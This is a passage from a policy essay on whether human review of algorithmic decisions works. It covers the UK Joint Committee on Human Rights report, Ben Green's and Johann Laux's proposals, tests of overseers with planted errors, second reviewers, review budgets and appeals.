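The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended one in its September 2026 report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Crick quotes the committee's statement that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. The committee said that a reviewer needs enough information and independence to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. An independent reviewer with two minutes per file would meet the committee's condition better than Crick's.

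The committee's point matters in Britain because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". If a signature counted as meaningful involvement, an organisation could avoid the safeguards for automated decisions by adding one. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the committee wants those safeguards strengthened. The committee also wants organisations to tell people when they use AI that could significantly affect them. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) describes one of the committee's examples, workplace monitoring that leads to unsubstantiated disciplinary action. California's SB 947 addresses this kind of case.

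In its press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that British law applies mainly when an organisation uses AI, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. Corrêa and her co-authors raise the opposite objection to the AI Act, that it gives designers most of the decisions about oversight although they do not know the setting in which it will take place. Both objections can be right, because a provider cannot give a reviewer more time and a deployer often cannot repair a biased model. The committee therefore wants duties for everyone who designs, develops or uses these systems, and a single oversight body to enforce them.

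The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, was less convinced that the country needs new law. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the regulator told the committee AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". A regulator can already ask an organisation what its reviewers do, and better enforcement might achieve a good deal, but it would not give the regulator power to test systems before their release, which the committee also wants. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

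## Proposals to make organisations answer for oversight

New York's hiring law and the EU's AI Act address whether a person takes part in a decision or has the right training and authority. Several researchers want organisations to show that this person catches errors. Some would require this evidence before an organisation may use the system.

### Green's argument

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen insist that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues against all three approaches in four steps:

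1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person can correct them.
2. People cannot reliably do this.
3. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, and agencies adopt systems that they should have repaired or rejected.
4. When such a system causes harm, the blame falls on the overseer, although agency leaders and vendors chose and built it.

For the second step, Green cites research in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Other studies found that training reduces automation bias without removing it, and that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green argues that such problems are to be expected, since governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions,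 which is harder than making their own.

Green's main example of false security is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries about errors and due process remain.

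The fourth step describes a moral crumple zone. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people using it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined.

The second step is the most open to challenge. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and he calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. Some failures are also weak evidence about human ability. Nobody could review a medical claim in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent, so that case does not show what a doctor with enough time would catch. The evidence justifies presuming that untested oversight does not work, but it does not show that oversight cannot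 work.

Green also makes an argument that does not depend on the second step. A perfect overseer would correct every false match in a police surveillance system, but the surveillance would continue and critics would find it harder to oppose. This will persuade only people who already think the surveillance is unjust, but it does show that testing overseers cannot settle whether a government should use a system at all.

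### Evidence first, then approval

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. In the first of its two stages, an agency writes a report justifying the system. It must check that the use does not cross a "red line", such as the ban on police facial recognition that he favours. It then considers how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. His recommendations are:

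| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, wholly or mainly | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that this improves decisions. Green suggests starting with cheap online experiments with lay people to find obvious problems, then testing the staff who will use the system. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use it, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups.

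In the second stage, the public or an elected body has to approve the report. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. A department publishes a report on how it will use the technology and what effects it expects, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting and votes. State and federal agencies could follow the American procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they addressed the comments in the final version.

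The Polish profiling system would probably have failed the first stage. The Ministry would have had to show that advisers could recognise a wrong profile, although nobody had established what a correct profile was. It would also have had to publish the scoring rules, which it kept secret until it lost in court.

Robodebt is a harder case for Green because a Cabinet committee of elected ministers approved it, although officials had left income averaging out of the proposal. Publishing a report might have helped, since community organisations could have spotted the flaw before the first letter went out. But officials willing to mislead ministers might also have misled the public. Elected representatives can also knowingly approve a harsh system, particularly when it affects a minority with little political influence. People harmed by such a system need a way to challenge it that does not depend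 on winning a vote.

### Institutionalised distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux includes courts and appeals in a wider set of checks on overseers and on the bodies that supervise them. He borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy because it builds in distrust, through elections, courts and limits on each institution's power. Laux applies this idea to human oversight, assuming that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. The table shows what his six principles could have changed in Poland's employment offices.

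| Principle | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Justification | The Ministry tests whether advisers can spot wrong profiles before it introduces the software |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors serve fixed terms, so they have less reason to please the Ministry in the hope of repeat work |
| Collective decisions | Three advisers decide together whether someone belongs in profile III |
| Limited competence of institutions | The Ministry, which wrote the formula, no longer reviews advisers' reasons for rejecting its results |
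| Justiciability and accountability | Unemployed people can appeal against their profile, and an overseer may be liable for deliberate or negligent failures |
| Transparency | People see their answers and score, and the Ministry publishes how many errors advisers catch |

Some of these changes would take much more staff time. About 30 per cent of people fell into profile III, so having three advisers at each of their interviews would have increased advisers' total interviewing time by roughly 60 per cent. An office might reserve the panel for disputed cases. The principles can also conflict, since auditors who leave after a fixed term take their knowledge of the system with them. Laux expects his principles to work more reliably against bad incentives than against a lack of competence.

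Distrust can also discourage the openness about mistakes that hospitals and airlines have tried to build, because an adviser who may be liable for negligence has a reason to hide hers. Distrust can be one-sided too. In Poland, the Ministry scrutinised only overrides, which pressured advisers to agree with the software.

A more basic problem arises when the organisation itself wants the unfair result. The EDPS warns that a system and its reviewer may both push towards the same outcome, such as excessive loan costs for customers or wages set to protect profits. It also concludes from the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment that overseers are reluctant to defy even discriminatory goals. The evidence for this is limited, but the concern applies directly to a company's internal checks. Three loan officers who all put returns first will reach the same decision as one, and a manager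 who reviews their overrides against company policy may even reverse the fair ones. The useful checks in such a bank are those that involve outsiders, such as appeals to an independent body and published test results.

### Checklists and measured performance

Holding an organisation to such principles requires a way to tell whether its oversight works. Langer and colleagues compare two ways of testing for compliance, checklists and experiments that measure what overseers do. A checklist takes few resources, but it can never be complete, because an inspector could always add more items about skills, shift lengths and working conditions.

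In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs and corrected them properly. Researchers could also compare different arrangements, such as two screen designs or two shift lengths. Such studies need specialists to design and interpret them, and the results from one workplace may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, since the software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, using an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer.

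Suppose two overseers each review the same 1,000 outputs. Testers have planted errors in 50 of them and confirmed that the other 950 are correct.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 50 | 20 (40%) | 5 (10%) |
| Correct outputs overridden, of 950 | 95 (10%) | 110 (11.6%) |
| All overrides, of 1,000 | 115 (11.5%) | 115 (11.5%) |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 17% | 4% |
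| Wrong decisions after review | 125 | 155 |

A and B both have an override rate of 11.5 per cent, and both could pass the same checklist, but A catches four times as many errors as B. B does no better than chance, since picking 115 outputs at random would catch about six errors on average.

Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish A from B. Allowing for chance, A's true catch rate is probably between 28 and 54 per cent, and B's between 4 and 21 per cent. With only five planted errors, A would be expected to catch two and B one or none, which is too small a difference to prove much.

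A looks worse in the last row of the table. Without review, 50 decisions would have been wrong. A corrects 20 of them but overrides 95 that were right, leaving 125 wrong. Her review is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least 4.75 times as much harm as overriding a correct output (95 divided by 20). For B, the figure is 22. An agency that published only catch rates would hide the harm done by overriding correct outputs. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues therefore lists the system's performance with and without oversight among the things to measure.

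Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose monitoring how often reviewers catch planted errors, along with average review time and the rates of overrides and escalations. An agency could mix planted cases into ordinary work, as airport screening software does with fictional threats. Reviewing 50 planted cases a year at five minutes each would take 100 caseworkers about 417 hours in total, roughly a quarter of one full-time job. Preparing realistic cases would take additional work. Nobody knows in advance which outputs are correct in real cases, so experts would have to re-examine a sample of overrides to find the unjustified ones.

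Planted errors work best where there is a right answer. A duplicated wage entry is a mistake, but experts may disagree about whether a ranking of job applicants is fair. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and that a system cannot satisfy them all at once. A regulator would have to choose one definition before counting errors, and a company could reasonably dispute that choice.

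### Second reviewers, samples and review budgets

Suppose a test shows that an agency's overseers perform like A. The agency could add a second reviewer, but the effect depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table assumes that both reviewers perform like A, make mistakes independently and spend five minutes on each output they review. The second reviewer looks only at cases where her view could change the result.

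| Arrangement | Hours | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct outputs overridden, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 83 | 20 | 95 |
| Two reviewers, and either can override | 157 | 32 | about 180 |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to override | 93 | 8 | about 10 |

The AI Act's rule for remote biometric identification resembles the middle row, because either of the two people who check a match can stop it. This makes sense when a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. An agency more worried about unjustified overrides might require both reviewers to agree to an override, but it would then catch fewer than half as many errors as it would with one reviewer.

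A second reviewer mainly guards against one person's prejudice, lapses or lack of knowledge. She adds little if she works under the same quota or already knows her colleague's decision, because the two will then tend to miss the same errors. The evidence from earlier cases is mixed. In Allegheny County, at least two people handled each report and staff compensated for many wrong scores, but nobody has measured the second person's separate effect. At Cigna, a second doctor upheld the refusal to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test, and the refusal stood until an outside reviewer reversed it.

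Langer and colleagues note in their seminar report that overseers may monitor every output or only selected ones. A could use the 83 hours she spends on 1,000 outputs to review a random sample of 100, spending 50 minutes on each. The sample would contain, on average, only five of the 50 errors, so even a flawless review of it would correct fewer errors than her hurried review of all 1,000. But the agency would gain an estimate of how often the system is wrong. If she found five errors in the sample, the true error rate would probably be between 2 and 11 per cent.

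Sampling therefore suits faults that recur across many cases, and it checks accepted outputs as well as overrides. But it does not protect someone whose case falls outside the sample, and it would not satisfy a law that requires a clinician to review every refusal. Finding a fault also does not ensure that the organisation acts on it. Before Robodebt began, Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that more than 95 per cent differed, but it went ahead with the scheme.

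Neither measure helps much if reviewers have no time. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore propose minimum review budgets, a guaranteed amount of reviewing time, for safety-critical decisions. They do not say how much time or what it would cost, and they describe their controls as illustrative, not universally validated. The main cost is staff. At Cigna, for example, five-minute reviews would require an estimated 78 full-time doctors.

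More time would probably help, since the EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure could worsen automation bias. But that evidence is indirect, and no study in the cases above tested a minimum review time. The time needed also varies with the task. In an example from the EDPS, an overseer checking a photograph can quickly confirm that it shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. A fixed minimum for every case would waste time on the first task. It may be better to guarantee reviewers a weekly total and let them decide which files need more of it.

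Kasneci and Kasneci call for both time and organisational protection. For naviHealth's case managers, the protection matters more, because a budget does not remove penalties for disagreeing with the software. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend that an organisation name someone responsible for the whole system and decide in advance what failure rate would make it stop using the system. A manager could then not simply explain away a poor test result.

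### Expense, weak regulators, gaming and delay

These measures cost money, and a small council or lender may not be able to afford them. Green would apply his process only above a certain level of risk, and councils that use the same product could share the cost of a test. If an organisation still cannot afford review that works, it should not claim the review as a safeguard. Poor decisions also cause losses, though people outside the organisation often bear them. The Australian government had to refund A$746 million collected under Robodebt, far more than a trial with a few hundred recipients would have cost. But most systems will never fail on that scale, so this comparison cannot justify an expensive test for every system.

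Regulators also have limited staff, and New York City's experience shows how much a weak regulator can miss. Green's approach would help by making the agency produce the evidence, so the regulator would only have to repeat some of the tests. If it retested one organisation in twenty, an organisation would expect to lose money by cheating as long as the fine was more than twenty times what it saved. The public can also find problems. At the seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described how users investigate harmful algorithms together and expose faults that formal audits miss. This works better for social media feeds, which millions of people can compare, than for confidential benefit decisions.

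An organisation might cheat by assigning its best reviewers to the test or suspending quotas for the week. This would be harder if an outside body planted errors in the ordinary queue without warning and changed them regularly. Staff may still learn to recognise planted cases, particularly if the testers reuse them. The test also has to count false alarms, and a good result should not replace complaints and random checks.

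Delay is a serious objection, because the old way of deciding can be worse. In Northampton County, the children at highest risk received more help when supervisors could see a score, and a long approval process would have postponed that benefit. Green would keep human decision-making by default until there is evidence for something better, but human decisions do not have to pass the same test. A sensible compromise would be quick approval for a limited trial, with full approval depending on the results. The trial would also produce much of the evidence that Green's first stage requires. Australia's experience suggests that the results should be published, since the government expanded Robodebt despite warning signs in its pilots.

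### Would full automation with good appeals do better?

In the example of the two overseers, the software alone made 50 wrong decisions, and the better overseer raised that number to 125. An agency could abolish routine review and spend the money on appeals. Green accepts a version of this, since his table allows a trustworthy algorithm to make decisions that need little discretion. He adds that too much human involvement can make such decisions worse.

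An effective appeals process strengthens the case for automation. Suppose that all 50 errors are wrongful refusals, and that A's unjustified overrides are payments to people who were not entitled to them, which nobody will appeal. Without appeals, her review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than 4.75 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. If half of the people wrongly refused appeal successfully, the figure rises to 9.5, because some of the errors she catches would have been corrected anyway. Automation may then be the better choice for a small refund that the agency can pay a week late, but wrongly refusing a benefit that keeps a family housed may easily do more than 9.5 times as much harm as wrongly paying it.

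Such a high appeal rate is unusual. Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to appeal, and at that rate appeals could correct only two or three of the 50 errors. Green objects that a right to human intervention after the decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. An agency could raise the appeal rate by explaining each refusal, accepting appeals by telephone and continuing payments while an appeal is pending. It would still need random checks to find errors affecting people who did not appeal.

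Robodebt came close to this model, but the tribunal corrected individual debts and not the method used to calculate them. Appeals can replace routine review only if a successful appeal leads the agency to look for the same error in other cases. The people who hear appeals can also face the same quotas and pressure to agree with the software as other overseers. An agency that relied on them would have to give them enough time and test whether they catch errors.
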